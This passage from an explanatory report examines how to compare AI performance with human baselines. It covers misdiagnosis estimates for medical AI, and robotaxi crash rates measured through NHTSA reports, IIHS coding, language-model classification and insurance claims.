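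The estimate depends on which studies it uses. In 2020 the team estimated that doctors miss 8.7 per cent of strokes, and in 2023, using the emergency review, it raised that estimate to 17.5 per cent. At the 2020 rate, missed strokes would seriously harm about 47,000 people a year instead of 94,000. Two emergency physicians and two stroke neurologists checked whether the 2023 rate was credible.

Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, defends the estimate and raises it to about 909,000 to reflect more recent medical visit numbers. The main argument is that the true figure can't be very different. About 3.3 million Americans die each year, and if diagnostic error accounts for 5 to 20 per cent of those deaths, it kills 164,000 to 656,000 people a year. Adding disabilities gives a range of 308,000 to 1.42 million serious harms.

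That range is too wide to give the estimate much support. The comparison with hospital data is also weaker support than it seems, because two very different figures were both judged plausible. In 2023 the team cited research implying about 135,000 serious harms a year among hospital inpatients, or 17 per cent of its total, and called that plausible. In 2025 Newman-Toker said the same of a new study of 675 cases at one Boston hospital, which would imply 376,000 harms if its results held nationally, or 41 per cent of the updated total. He acknowledges that the Boston patients, all on general medical wards, may not represent hospital patients elsewhere.

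### Why hospital death totals differ so much

Estimates of deaths from medical error have disagreed for even longer. *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, put deaths in American hospitals at 44,000 to 98,000 a year. The lower figure was extrapolated to the whole country from the Utah and Colorado chart study, and the higher one from the Harvard study of New York. In 2016 Makary and Daniel pooled four later studies and estimated about 250,000 deaths a year, which would make medical error the country's third leading cause of death. A 2020 meta-analysis by Rodwin and colleagues estimated about 22,000 preventable deaths a year.

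| Estimate | What it counts | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* (1999) | Hospital deaths from any medical error | 44,000–98,000 |
| Makary and Daniel (2016) | Hospital deaths from any medical error | About 250,000 |
| Rodwin and colleagues (2020) | Preventable hospital deaths | About 22,000 |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) | Hospital deaths linked to misdiagnosis | 72,000–105,000 |
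| Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) | All deaths linked to misdiagnosis | 371,000 |

Much of the gap between the second and third rows arises because the researchers started from different data. Makary and Daniel took death rates from studies of hospital admissions and applied them to every admission in the country. Science-Based Medicine's *Are medical errors really the third most common cause of death* objects that the underlying studies were small. If reviewers examine 1,000 admissions and link 7 deaths to errors, applying that rate to 35 million admissions gives 245,000 deaths. Each death the reviewers reclassify then changes the national total by 35,000.

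Rodwin and colleagues used studies of patients who had died, in which reviewers judged 3.1 per cent of the deaths preventable. By contrast, *Do medical errors really kill a quarter of a million people* (2016), a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence, calculates that Makary and Daniel's total would mean errors caused some 35 per cent of the 715,000 deaths in American hospitals. With Newman-Toker and colleagues' higher count of about 980,000 hospital deaths, the share would still be a quarter.

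The two approaches also treat dying patients differently. If a nurse gives the wrong drug to someone with days to live, a study of errors may link the death to the mistake, while a reviewer asked about preventability may say that the patient would have died anyway. Low estimates may be undercounts, because reviewers who rely on charts can miss a wrong diagnosis that nobody wrote down.

Newman-Toker and colleagues' hospital figures can include patients whom better care would not have saved. One figure, 82,000, comes from research suggesting that autopsies on everyone who died in hospital would reveal a major diagnostic error in 8.4 per cent. The error was directly responsible for the death in only half of those cases, and counting just that half would give 41,000.

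### What a burden leaves out

Even an accurate national total would be the wrong figure to compare with an AI system's error rate, because it depends on the number of patients as well as on how well doctors diagnose them. Newman-Toker raised the estimate from 795,000 to 909,000 because the number of visits was larger, not because doctors had become less accurate.

The total also leaves out false alarms, in which a doctor diagnoses a disease that the patient doesn't have. Newman-Toker and colleagues started with people who had each disease and estimated how many of those cases doctors had missed, which excluded people without the disease. They explain that counting false alarms would require data on patients' symptoms and on what happened to them later.

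This omission favours software that raises too many false alarms. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 dizzy patients, 40 are having a stroke. Doctors miss 7 of the strokes and wrongly suspect a stroke in 50 of the other patients. The software misses 2 strokes but wrongly flags 300 of the other patients. It makes 71 per cent fewer errors than the doctors if only missed strokes are counted, but 302 errors to their 57 if false alarms are included. Newman-Toker and colleagues themselves warn that trading missed diagnoses for false alarms "should not be considered 'improving diagnosis'".

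Some of the harm from misdiagnosis has little to do with a doctor's reasoning. AHRQ's *Defining Diagnostic Errors and Diagnostic Performance* advises anyone measuring diagnostic error to consider systems, team members and patients as well as the clinician's decisions. In the claims study, 10.1 per cent of the serious cancer cases involved a patient who never received a test result. A program that reads scans perfectly would not have helped if the clinic had still failed to pass on the report.

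Of the serious claims with an identified cause, 34.9 per cent involved a communication problem and 22.0 per cent a problem with clinical systems, such as following up results. Poor clinical judgment was a factor in 85.7 per cent, and most cases had several causes. Only 5.4 per cent had a communication or systems problem without a lapse of judgment, so better reasoning might have helped in most serious cases. But malpractice claims have to allege that someone was careless, so they may understate how often a system fails when every individual behaves reasonably.

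A national total of misdiagnoses is hard to use as a baseline for medical AI, mainly because it has no denominator that matches the cases an AI would see. The same research can yield very different error rates depending on who is included.

| Cases in the denominator | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a Big Three disease | Missed or late diagnosis | 11.1% |
| Patients with a Big Three disease | Death or serious disability after a missed or late diagnosis | 4.4% |
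| All healthcare visits | Death or serious disability after a missed or late diagnosis | About 0.08% |
| X-rays with something abnormal on them | Radiologist's error | About 30% |
| All X-rays in ordinary practice | Radiologist's error | 3.5–4% |

Suppose a program makes errors on 10 per cent of the X-rays in a test. That is a third of the 30 per cent rate for radiologists, but two and a half times the 4 per cent rate. The right comparison depends on how many of the test images were abnormal and how hard they were to read. Even a rate for a single disease may be the wrong baseline. According to Newman-Toker, emergency departments miss strokes about 14 times as often when the main symptom is dizziness as when it is weakness. If a company tested its software on patients with obvious weakness and compared the result with the 17.5 per cent average for all strokes, the software would look better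 than it is.

National totals can also mislead readers about the benefits of AI. Newman-Toker and colleagues calculate that halving diagnostic errors for the 15 listed diseases could prevent about 200,000 serious harms a year. A developer whose software halves errors in a test can't claim it would prevent that many. The software would have to reach the patients whom doctors now misdiagnose, doctors would have to act on its advice, and treatment would have to work in time.

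### What comparison would be needed

A fair comparison gives doctors and software the same patients and the same information, and judges both against the same standard. Amoei and colleagues open by citing the national figure, but they propose a test of this kind. Each hospital would record a clinician's diagnosis before revealing the software's, run a fixed version of the software on the same case, and sort the results into four groups.

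In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and the software in 7.5 per cent. Those rates provide a baseline and a comparison, which no national total can supply. The table also shows that the software could correct up to 80 of the clinicians' 95 errors. In practice it would correct fewer, because clinicians would sometimes reject good advice, and it could introduce some of the 60 errors that only it makes. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. They would therefore repeat the test with clinicians using the software.

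The hospital would also have to use the same method for doctors and software to find out what happened to patients after they went home. Newman-Toker describes research at two hospitals that found 18 times as much harm from diagnostic error when researchers followed patients up, including by telephone, as when they reviewed charts that showed warning signs. If the doctors' figure came from charts and the software's from follow-up, equally accurate software could look 18 times as harmful.

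Serious harm is rare, so tests that measure it need many cases, which makes them expensive. If 1 per cent of cases result in serious harm, a hospital would need about 1,000 cases to expect ten instances. At the national average of 0.08 per cent of visits, it would need about 12,500 visits.

For harm on that scale, hospitals could use routine records instead. Newman-Toker and Pines both recommend Symptom-disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE), which can check, for example, whether more patients sent home from an emergency department with "benign" dizziness soon return with a stroke than chance would produce. A trial could assign some emergency departments to use the software and others to work without it, then compare these returns and the number of unnecessary scans. The departments without the software would supply the human baseline.

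## How are robotaxi crashes made comparable with human ones?

Robotaxi companies have had to report collisions so slight that many human drivers would drive off without reporting them. To compare crash rates fairly, researchers must either add the human crashes that nobody reported or remove the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported. Both adjustments aim to count the same share of crashes for robotaxis and human drivers.

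### What companies have had to report

The SGO has always defined a crash very broadly. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) defines it as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. The operator may have to report a crash even if the automated car touched nothing. For example, when one motorist runs into another behind a robotaxi that braked sharply, the operator must report the crash if someone alleges that the braking contributed to it. Police do not record an untouched vehicle as part of a crash.

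The definition is still in force, but companies no longer have to report every crash that meets it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, gives operators five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag or leads to a tow. The same deadline applies if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Operators report some less serious crashes monthly, and no longer have to report many others.

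| Event | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the robotaxi and causes minor damage | Report any damage | Report damage likely to exceed $1,000 |
| The robotaxi hits a vehicle or object and causes minor damage | Report any damage | Report any damage |
| A pedestrian allegedly contributes to a crash but is unhurt and untouched | Report within a day | Report only if the crash qualifies for another reason |
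| Two companies are responsible for the same car | Both report | Usually one reports |
| A truck tows a car that was using driver assistance | Report | Report only if the crash qualifies for another reason |

NHTSA says it designed the new limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS studied 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and found that the automated car had stopped before impact in 429 of them. They judged 368 of those too minor for an ordinary person to report to the police.

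The amendment brings the SGO closer to police practice, but it changes the mix of crashes in the filings as well as their number. The automated car was the striking vehicle in 68 of the 736 crashes, or 9 per cent. If the new rule had removed all 368 minor collisions with a stopped car, the same 68 would have made up 18 per cent of the rest. An analyst comparing the two periods might conclude that robotaxis had become twice as likely to be the striking vehicle in a crash, when only the reporting rule had changed.

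A $1,000 damage threshold can capture more minor crashes for robotaxis than for human-driven cars. IIHS points out that driverless cars carry expensive sensors that a minor impact can damage, so a bump that would cost a motorist a few hundred dollars can cost a robotaxi operator far more. Operators also have a stronger incentive than motorists to report a crash, since failing to do so can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

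### Raising the human rate

Waymo makes most of its adjustments to the human side of the comparison. It concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, which police are more likely to hear about than dents. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with these results:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference | Human rate raised for unreported crashes? |
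|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Yes |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | No |
| Crash in which the vehicle's own airbag deployed | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower | No |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | No |

Waymo also excludes crashes it has reported if nothing touched its car or the car was waiting in a legal parking space, because police data do not count such vehicles.

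Waymo assumes that police miss 32 per cent of injury crashes, the national estimate by Blincoe and colleagues. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower instead of 82 per cent. The correction matters more in Los Angeles, where Waymo's advantage is smaller. It raises the estimated reduction there from 49 to 65 per cent.

The airbag figures are a useful check because an airbag's deployment doesn't depend on whether anyone reports a minor injury. Waymo doesn't correct the human airbag rate, since nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes police miss. They probably miss some, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. The uncorrected airbag result is also 82 per cent, so the injury result is less likely to depend on a mistaken correction.

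The serious-injury result is the most impressive in the table but is based on the fewest crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than people would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 58 for people. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity. If the report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo lists the severity as unknown. If three pending reports later confirmed serious injuries, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent, which is still large. Such delays can only make the published figure too favourable to Waymo.

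The 2025 amendment may also have opened a gap in the count of minor injuries. Waymo states that the SGO requires companies to report every crash with an alleged injury. That was true of the earlier version but not of the current one. If a van hits a stationary robotaxi, causes $600 of damage and leaves a passenger with neck pain that doesn't need hospital treatment, the crash meets none of the reporting criteria. Waymo may well report such a crash anyway, but nobody could tell from the SGO files whether it had.

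More than four-fifths of Waymo's miles were driven after 2024, so the new rule probably covers most of them. The rule could hide front-to-rear collisions, which account for 88 of the about 183 injury crashes that Waymo's figures imply. Even so, a very large number of injury crashes would have to be missing to change the conclusion. If 100 injury crashes had gone unreported, Waymo's rate would still be 72 per cent below the human one.

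### Asking whether a person would have called the police

Teoh and colleagues instead left the police-reported human rate unchanged and removed the robotaxi crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported.

They began with 1,692 SGO records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing superseded versions and duplicates, such as General Motors' reports of crashes that its robotaxi company, Cruise, had already reported, left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that had happened off public roads, had happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris or a parking gate coming down on a car. They also excluded two incidents whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

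For each of these incidents, the researchers read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police. They tried to disregard the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. They based their judgment on the nature of the impact, the damage and any injuries, not on repair costs or towing alone. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged a police report unlikely. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the cases that remained in dispute.

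Of the 736 incidents, 80 were judged reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. Including the possible cases, 22 per cent were reportable. The share rose from 14 per cent when the automated car had stopped to 43 per cent when it was travelling at 11 to 44 mph. Five of the six head-on crashes were reportable, compared with 7 of the 94 crashes in which a vehicle was reversing.

Waymo's cars, the only ones with published mileage, had 372 of the 736 incidents while driving about 50 million miles without a human at the wheel. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

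| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless incidents in the study | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those coded yes or maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those coded yes | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Every row uses the same cars, miles and human drivers. Waymo's cars crash nearly twice as often as people or about an eighth as often, depending on how serious an incident must be to count. Chance has a much smaller effect, as the 95 per cent confidence interval for the middle row runs from 60 to 75 per cent below the human rate.

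The top row compares almost every contact a robotaxi had with only those human crashes that reached the police, which is unfair to Waymo. The bottom row omits 39 incidents that a person might have reported. Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row as the cautious option because it counts all of those incidents, which makes Waymo look worse than leaving them out would.

Raising the human rate for crashes of every severity would give a very different answer. Blincoe and colleagues' estimates imply that police record about 47 per cent of all American crashes. Dividing 4.06 by 0.47 gives a human rate of about 8.6, and Waymo's 7.4 would be only 14 per cent lower, not 68. The crashes people fail to report are probably unlike the minor incidents that robotaxi companies file; if they were alike, the two methods would agree. People answering a telephone survey don't recall many of the faint contacts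 that a robotaxi's sensors detect, or don't think of them as crashes. This is a good reason to apply the correction only to injuries, as Waymo does.

The two methods give nearly the same reduction in injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for people, a reduction of 81 per cent, compared with 82 per cent in Waymo's own study. Both rates are much lower than those in Waymo's study. Teoh and colleagues did not correct the human figure, and across all companies they dismissed 31 of the 56 crashes with minor injuries as too slight to report. The similar percentages are reassuring, but both studies depend on company filings and police data, so a fault in either source could affect both results.

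### How much could the judgments be wrong?

Whether a reasonable person would call the police is a matter of opinion, and Teoh and colleagues say this subjectivity is perhaps the main limitation of their study. They counted 64 reportable crashes, whereas Waymo's cars would have had about 203 at the human rate. Coding errors alone are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 incidents they judged not to warrant a call.

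The results for single cities are less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 reportable crashes, a rate 35 per cent below the human one, and 14 more crashes would have erased the difference. In Austin it had two, which put its rate slightly above the human one. If the researchers had excluded one of those crashes, Waymo's rate would have been about 48 per cent below.

Phoenix has a different problem, because Arizona's reporting threshold is only $300. The researchers applied the same test to robotaxi crashes in every city, so the human rate in Phoenix may include minor crashes of a kind they excluded for Waymo. Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix and had its largest reduction there, 76 per cent, part of which could come from the lower threshold.

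Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against the parts of the SGO form that show police involvement, such as whether an agency was investigating. Police were involved in 68 per cent of the incidents coded yes, 42 per cent of those coded maybe and 16 per cent of those coded no. The steady decline suggests the coding was consistent. The researchers also infer that they probably overcounted robotaxi crashes, because many of those they counted had no recorded police involvement.

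The totals don't clearly support that inference. Police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, slightly more than the 159 that the researchers counted as reportable. But about half of those 180 were incidents the researchers had dismissed. There were so many noes that 16 per cent of them is about 92 incidents, compared with about 88 among the yeses and maybes.

If the same percentages held for Waymo's driverless cars, counting crashes by police involvement would give a total of about 83 instead of 64. Waymo's rate would then be about 1.7 crashes per million miles, 59 per cent below the human rate. Even that rate may be too high, because police involvement does not always lead to a crash report. An officer might come only because an empty car is blocking a lane.

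As another check, Jang asked a language model to apply a written version of the reasonable-person test. On incidents selected to match those in the IIHS study, the model answered yes or maybe for 26.8 per cent, compared with the researchers' 21.6 per cent. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion would give about 79, and a rate 61 per cent below the human one.

Some of the difference probably comes from the coding rules. Jang told the model to answer yes if anyone complained of pain or if a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Teoh and colleagues sometimes discounted pain, and they coded 33 of 39 collisions with pedestrians as not reportable. They note that the SGO requires companies to report even extremely minor contacts with pedestrians. But a driver who bumped a pedestrian might also worry more about the consequences than one who bumped a van.

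### When the company leaves out the airbag

Both the researchers and the language model had to rely on narratives written by the companies whose cars had crashed. NHTSA publishes the text as submitted, apart from redactions, which companies can request for confidential business information. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly every narrative, and some had no readable text. Phrases such as "sustained minor damage" could describe anything from a scratch to a bent door.

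Jang measured how often companies omitted important facts by comparing the narratives with the separate fields on the same form.

| Recorded in a separate field | Incidents | Model answered no because the narrative omitted the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Airbag deployment | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Police agency | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

The model rarely deviated from the rules. Among the details that narratives mentioned, it missed an injury in only 2 cases, a police agency in 3 and an airbag in none. Jang therefore regards the narrative-based share of reportable crashes as a minimum.

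Omissions of this kind make robotaxis look safer, because they lower the robotaxi crash count and leave the human rate unchanged. They need not be deliberate, since an employee who has already ticked the box for an airbag may see no need to mention it in the narrative. For airbags and injuries, an analyst can avoid the problem by reading the fields as well as the narrative. Teoh and colleagues did this for airbags, but they used the police fields only to check their answers afterwards.

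Jang also made controlled changes to 50 narratives to test whether irrelevant details could sway the language model. Adding an injury, an airbag or a police visit raised the model's answer in at least 94 per cent of cases, as it should. But about 18 per cent of the edits that should have made no difference also changed the answer. Changing only the operator's name did so in 14 per cent of cases. People may be just as easily influenced, but nobody has run the same test on the IIHS researchers.

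Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because the number of reports grows with every city that robotaxis enter, so software may have to take over reading them. A language model can read thousands of narratives, but it cannot recover facts that the company left out.

### Keeping only what survives every definition

Jang doesn't try to find the one correct definition of a reportable crash. Instead, the study uses several defensible definitions and accepts a difference between robotaxis and people only if it appears under all of them. The comparison covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, although the results below concern only the driverless ones. The number that qualify varies almost threefold:

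| Definition of a reportable crash | Incidents that qualify, out of 828 |
|---|---|
| Injury beyond a complaint of pain, an airbag deployment, or a tow of any vehicle | 243 |
| The same, but counting only tows of the other party's vehicle | 119 |
| The same, but ignoring tows | 103 |
| A reasonable person would report it: yes | 230 |
| A reasonable person would report it: yes or maybe | 295 |

The first three rows differ mainly because of robotaxi tows, which often reflect the fleet's recovery policy rather than the damage. Of the 2,450 incidents in Jang's data up to 2026, 1,052 meet the definition that includes any tow, but 668 of those (nearly two-thirds) qualify only because the robotaxi was towed.

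Counting those tows can suggest a safety problem that doesn't exist. If any tow counts, backing crashes make up about ten times as large a share of robotaxi crashes as of human ones. If only the other party's tow counts, none of the robotaxi's backing crashes qualifies, and same-direction sideswipes fall from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it. A regulator using the wider definition might mistake frequent towing for a driving fault and order a company to fix how its cars reverse and change lanes. The amended SGO still requires a report within five days after any tow, so a count of those reports has the same weakness.

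Companies also record driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver when nobody is at the wheel, while Cruise entered a remote operator. In Jang's data for 2021 to 2024, selecting only "none" gives 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, so an analyst could mistake results about Waymo for results about robotaxis in general. Jang therefore ran every comparison with and without the remotely supervised cars.

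Two differences in the mix of crash types held under every definition. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, both made up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human ones. With remotely supervised cars included, the robotaxi share was 19 to 56 per cent of the human share for single-vehicle crashes and 23 to 46 per cent for turning crashes.

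The single-vehicle result is the more reliable one. The language model tended to put too many robotaxi crashes in that category, so correcting its mistakes would widen the difference. Human drivers are also especially likely to leave single-vehicle crashes unreported, so police files probably understate the human share. Studies that account for mileage support the result. Teoh and colleagues found 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile for Waymo, and Waymo reports 2 such crashes with injuries, compared with 72 expected for human drivers over the same mileage.

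The turning result depends more on how accurately the model classified the narratives, because no field on the SGO form identifies this kind of crash. Jang tested the result by counting every robotaxi crash in which either vehicle was making a left turn or a U-turn, which should overcount them. The robotaxi share was still below the human share in the basic comparison, but it was above the human share once Jang weighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which robotaxis drive. The finding holds under different definitions of a reportable crash, but it could still be wrong if the model often missed turning crashes.

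Comparing shares of crashes doesn't require mileage data, so Jang could include every company that files reports. But these shares, like the 94 per cent figure for human error, can't show who crashes more often per mile.

Teoh and colleagues judged 35 per cent of Cruise's incidents reportable, compared with 18 per cent of Waymo's. Cruise's cars may have had worse crashes, or the company may have filed fewer trivial ones. Of Cruise's 50 reportable crashes, 41 happened in driverless operation, which the company ended in October 2023. The SGO files don't include the miles those driverless cars drove, so nobody can calculate from them whether the cars crashed more or less often than people.

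## Do motor insurance claims give a fairer comparison than police reports?

Insurance claims avoid some of the biggest problems with police reports. A crash can enter the record when someone claims for the damage, even if neither the police nor a company files a report. But a comparison of claims is fair only if people are as willing to claim against a robotaxi company as against a private driver, and no one appears to have published a measurement of that. The main public comparison dates from 2024 and includes only 11 robotaxi claims.

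### What a liability claim records

Third-party liability insurance pays for the harm a driver does to other people and their property. If a motorist hits a parked van, the van's owner can claim from the motorist's insurer, which decides whether its customer was responsible. Police reports and SGO filings cover crashes regardless of who was at fault.

This matters for robotaxis because other vehicles often hit them while they are stationary. Suppose robotaxis and people each have 10 crashes with other cars over the same distance, and the robotaxis cause 2 of theirs while people cause 5. The crash counts would be equal, but the robotaxis could have 60 per cent fewer liability claims. Claims therefore come closer to measuring error, though crash counts better reflect a passenger's risk of being in a collision.

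*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) found about 5.6 SGO crashes per million Waymo miles between June 2025 and April 2026. The 2024 study found 0.43 liability claims per million miles. The periods differ, but Waymo's SGO rate through the end of 2024 was even higher.

Insurers also hear about more minor crashes by human drivers than appear in police records. Drivers in NHTSA's telephone survey had reported 79 per cent of damaged vehicles to insurers, but some would have claimed on their own policies, so the share that led to a liability claim was probably lower.

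Liability claims almost entirely miss errors that injure only the driver who made them. Someone who is driving alone, hits a tree and breaks an arm has nobody to claim against. A robotaxi passenger hurt in the same kind of crash can claim against the operator, so injury claims make human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

### The Swiss Re comparison

Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) compared human and autonomous drivers in a joint technical report by Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies. Scanlon, one of the Waymo researchers behind the police-based benchmarks, was a co-author. Both companies had a stake in the subject. A Swiss Re executive told InsurTech Magazine (2025) that such research can "provide the framework needed to support widespread adoption" of autonomous vehicles.

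The study covered 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to Waymo (2024), the human baseline came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo calls liability claims "a proxy for at-fault collisions". The researchers calibrated the baseline by postcode to match the areas where Waymo operates, and made a second baseline from recent cars with modern driver assistance.

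| | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| Implied claims against human drivers over the same distance | About 75 | About 25 |
| Implied claims against human drivers of recent cars | About 64 | About 20 |
| Waymo compared with all human drivers | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Waymo compared with drivers of recent cars | 86% lower | 90% lower |

The estimated reductions are uncertain because there were so few claims. If the human rates are exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 77 to 95 per cent for property damage and from 71 to 99 per cent for injuries, so both reductions are large even at the low end.

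The human mileage is less certain than Waymo's, because insurers don't log every trip. An earlier Swiss Re and Waymo study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found no injury claims, and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles against 3.26 for human drivers. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, objected that the study's human rate used estimates of how far insured people drive in a year, which may be inaccurate. The larger study probably has the same weakness. But if people had really driven 20 per cent further than estimated, its reduction in property-damage claims would fall only from 88 to about 86 per cent, and the difference would disappear only if they had driven about eight times as far as estimated.

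The calibration may matter more. Swiss Re's totals come to roughly 2.5 claims per million miles, while the calibrated baseline implies about 4. If the totals include both kinds of claim, skipping the calibration would put Waymo's claim rate about 83 per cent below that of human drivers instead of 89 per cent.

No newer public comparison of robotaxi claims appears to have replaced Swiss Re's 2024 study, which Jang's October 2026 study of crash types still cites for claims. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than ten times the 25.3 million miles that Swiss Re's study covered. If Waymo's claim rates had stayed the same, a repeat covering the longer distance would have about 97 property-damage claims and 21 injury claims, and the interval for injuries would narrow to about 88 to 95 per cent.

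### Would people claim as often against a robotaxi?

If people are more or less likely to claim against a robotaxi than against a private driver after the same crash, the real reductions differ from the published ones:

| Chance of a claim against a robotaxi, relative to a private driver | Real reduction, property damage | Real reduction, injury |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 94% | 96% |
| The same | 88% | 92% |
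| Half | 76% | 84% |
| A quarter | 52% | 68% |
| An eighth | 4% | 36% |

The most obvious reason for people to claim more often against a robotaxi is that they can recover more money. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), state minimums for autonomous vehicle liability cover range from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Suppose an injury is worth $200,000 and the private driver who caused it has $50,000 of cover and no savings. A lawyer on a 35 per cent fee, as is usual in malpractice cases, would earn $17,500 from that driver's insurer but $70,000 from a robotaxi company's. Lawyers may therefore take some cases against a robotaxi company that they would turn down against a private driver.

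Publicity could have the same effect. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a Florida case over a Tesla in which a jury awarded $329 million. In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), an underwriter warns that lower injury rates may not reduce insurers' losses on robotaxis in American courts. "Nuclear verdicts" are exceptionally large jury awards. They raise the cost of each claim, which the Swiss Re percentages don't measure, but may also encourage more people to claim.

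If Waymo's wealth and publicity bring more claims, the published reductions understate its advantage, though perhaps not by much for property damage. If people already claimed for 79 per cent of the damage that private drivers cause, they could claim at most 27 per cent more often for the same damage by a robotaxi. At that limit, the real reduction would be about 91 per cent, though the limit does not apply to unfounded claims.

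Video probably has the opposite effect. After a crash between two private cars, each driver can blame the other, and an insurer may have little more than their word to go on. A robotaxi's cameras can show that it was standing still, which discourages weak claims against it. Weak claims against human drivers would stay in the baseline, making people look worse by comparison. Video can also help a claimant with a sound case, but only if the company hands it over. In *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade body for insurers, says it wants crash data, images and video to be available to everyone involved on reasonable terms.

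A robotaxi company can also pay for a dented door before the owner contacts an insurer. If such payments are missing from the claims data, the robotaxi looks safer than it is. Private drivers also settle small damage in cash, so the comparison favors whichever side does this more.

Claims data may also miss some crashes because it is unclear who was at fault. APCIA warns that this uncertainty could make it harder for crash victims to obtain compensation. Clyde & Co expects more claimants to sue manufacturers and parts suppliers under product liability law, instead of suing a driver for negligence. A count limited to motor policies would miss any claim made on a product liability policy.

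Crash data offer only an indirect test of whether people are reluctant to claim against robotaxis. Waymo's injury crashes were 82 per cent below the human rate, while its injury claims were 92 per cent below. Its cars had about 12 injury claims for every 100 injury crashes, compared with about 26 for human drivers. Reluctance to claim could explain that gap, but so could robotaxis being at fault less often, since they were seldom the striking vehicle. The figures also come from different periods, and Waymo's two injury claims are too few to rule out chance. Waymo's advantage in property damage claims would disappear only if people were about one-eighth as likely to claim against a robotaxi as against a human driver, which seems implausible.

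### Claims that have not arrived or been settled

A recent claims record is always incomplete. Someone with a sore neck may wait months before seeing a lawyer, and the insurer may then take years to resolve the claim, as also happens in medicine. Until then, nobody knows whether the open claim will lead to a payment. Actuaries allow for the delay by raising the recent count in proportion to how much the counts for older years grew over time.

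The delay matters most for a fleet that is growing fast. Waymo's mileage rose from 3.8 million in the first Swiss Re study to 25.3 million in the second, so about 85 per cent of the second study's miles were new. If insurers had received 95 per cent of the eventual injury claims against human drivers by the cut-off date, but only 60 per cent of those against Waymo, the real reduction would be about 87 per cent instead of 92. Property owners usually claim sooner, so this bias affects the property-damage result less.

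Counting open claims can also make a robotaxi look worse if they later close without payment. With only two injury claims, one such closure would have raised the reduction to 96 per cent, and one more claim arriving late would have lowered it to 88 per cent.

Robotaxi claims may also arrive sooner than human drivers' claims, because sensors alert the company to a crash immediately. An early count would then be more complete for robotaxis and would make them look worse. Jang's pricing paper predicts faster claims from vehicles with sensors but leaves modeling the effect to future work, so actuaries may not yet know how far to adjust.

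### What insurers say they still need

American insurers were still asking for better evidence in 2026. In February, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), whose members write 53 per cent of the country's motor insurance, told the Senate that questions remain about the "completeness and reliability of industry-reported data". Its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026) backs a bill that would make companies report their total mileage. In July, after IIHS published its crash comparison, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reported that NAMIC still wanted "credible claims data" before insurers priced automated miles differently from human ones. NAMIC wanted data on the frequency, size and causes of losses, and on the cost of repairs.

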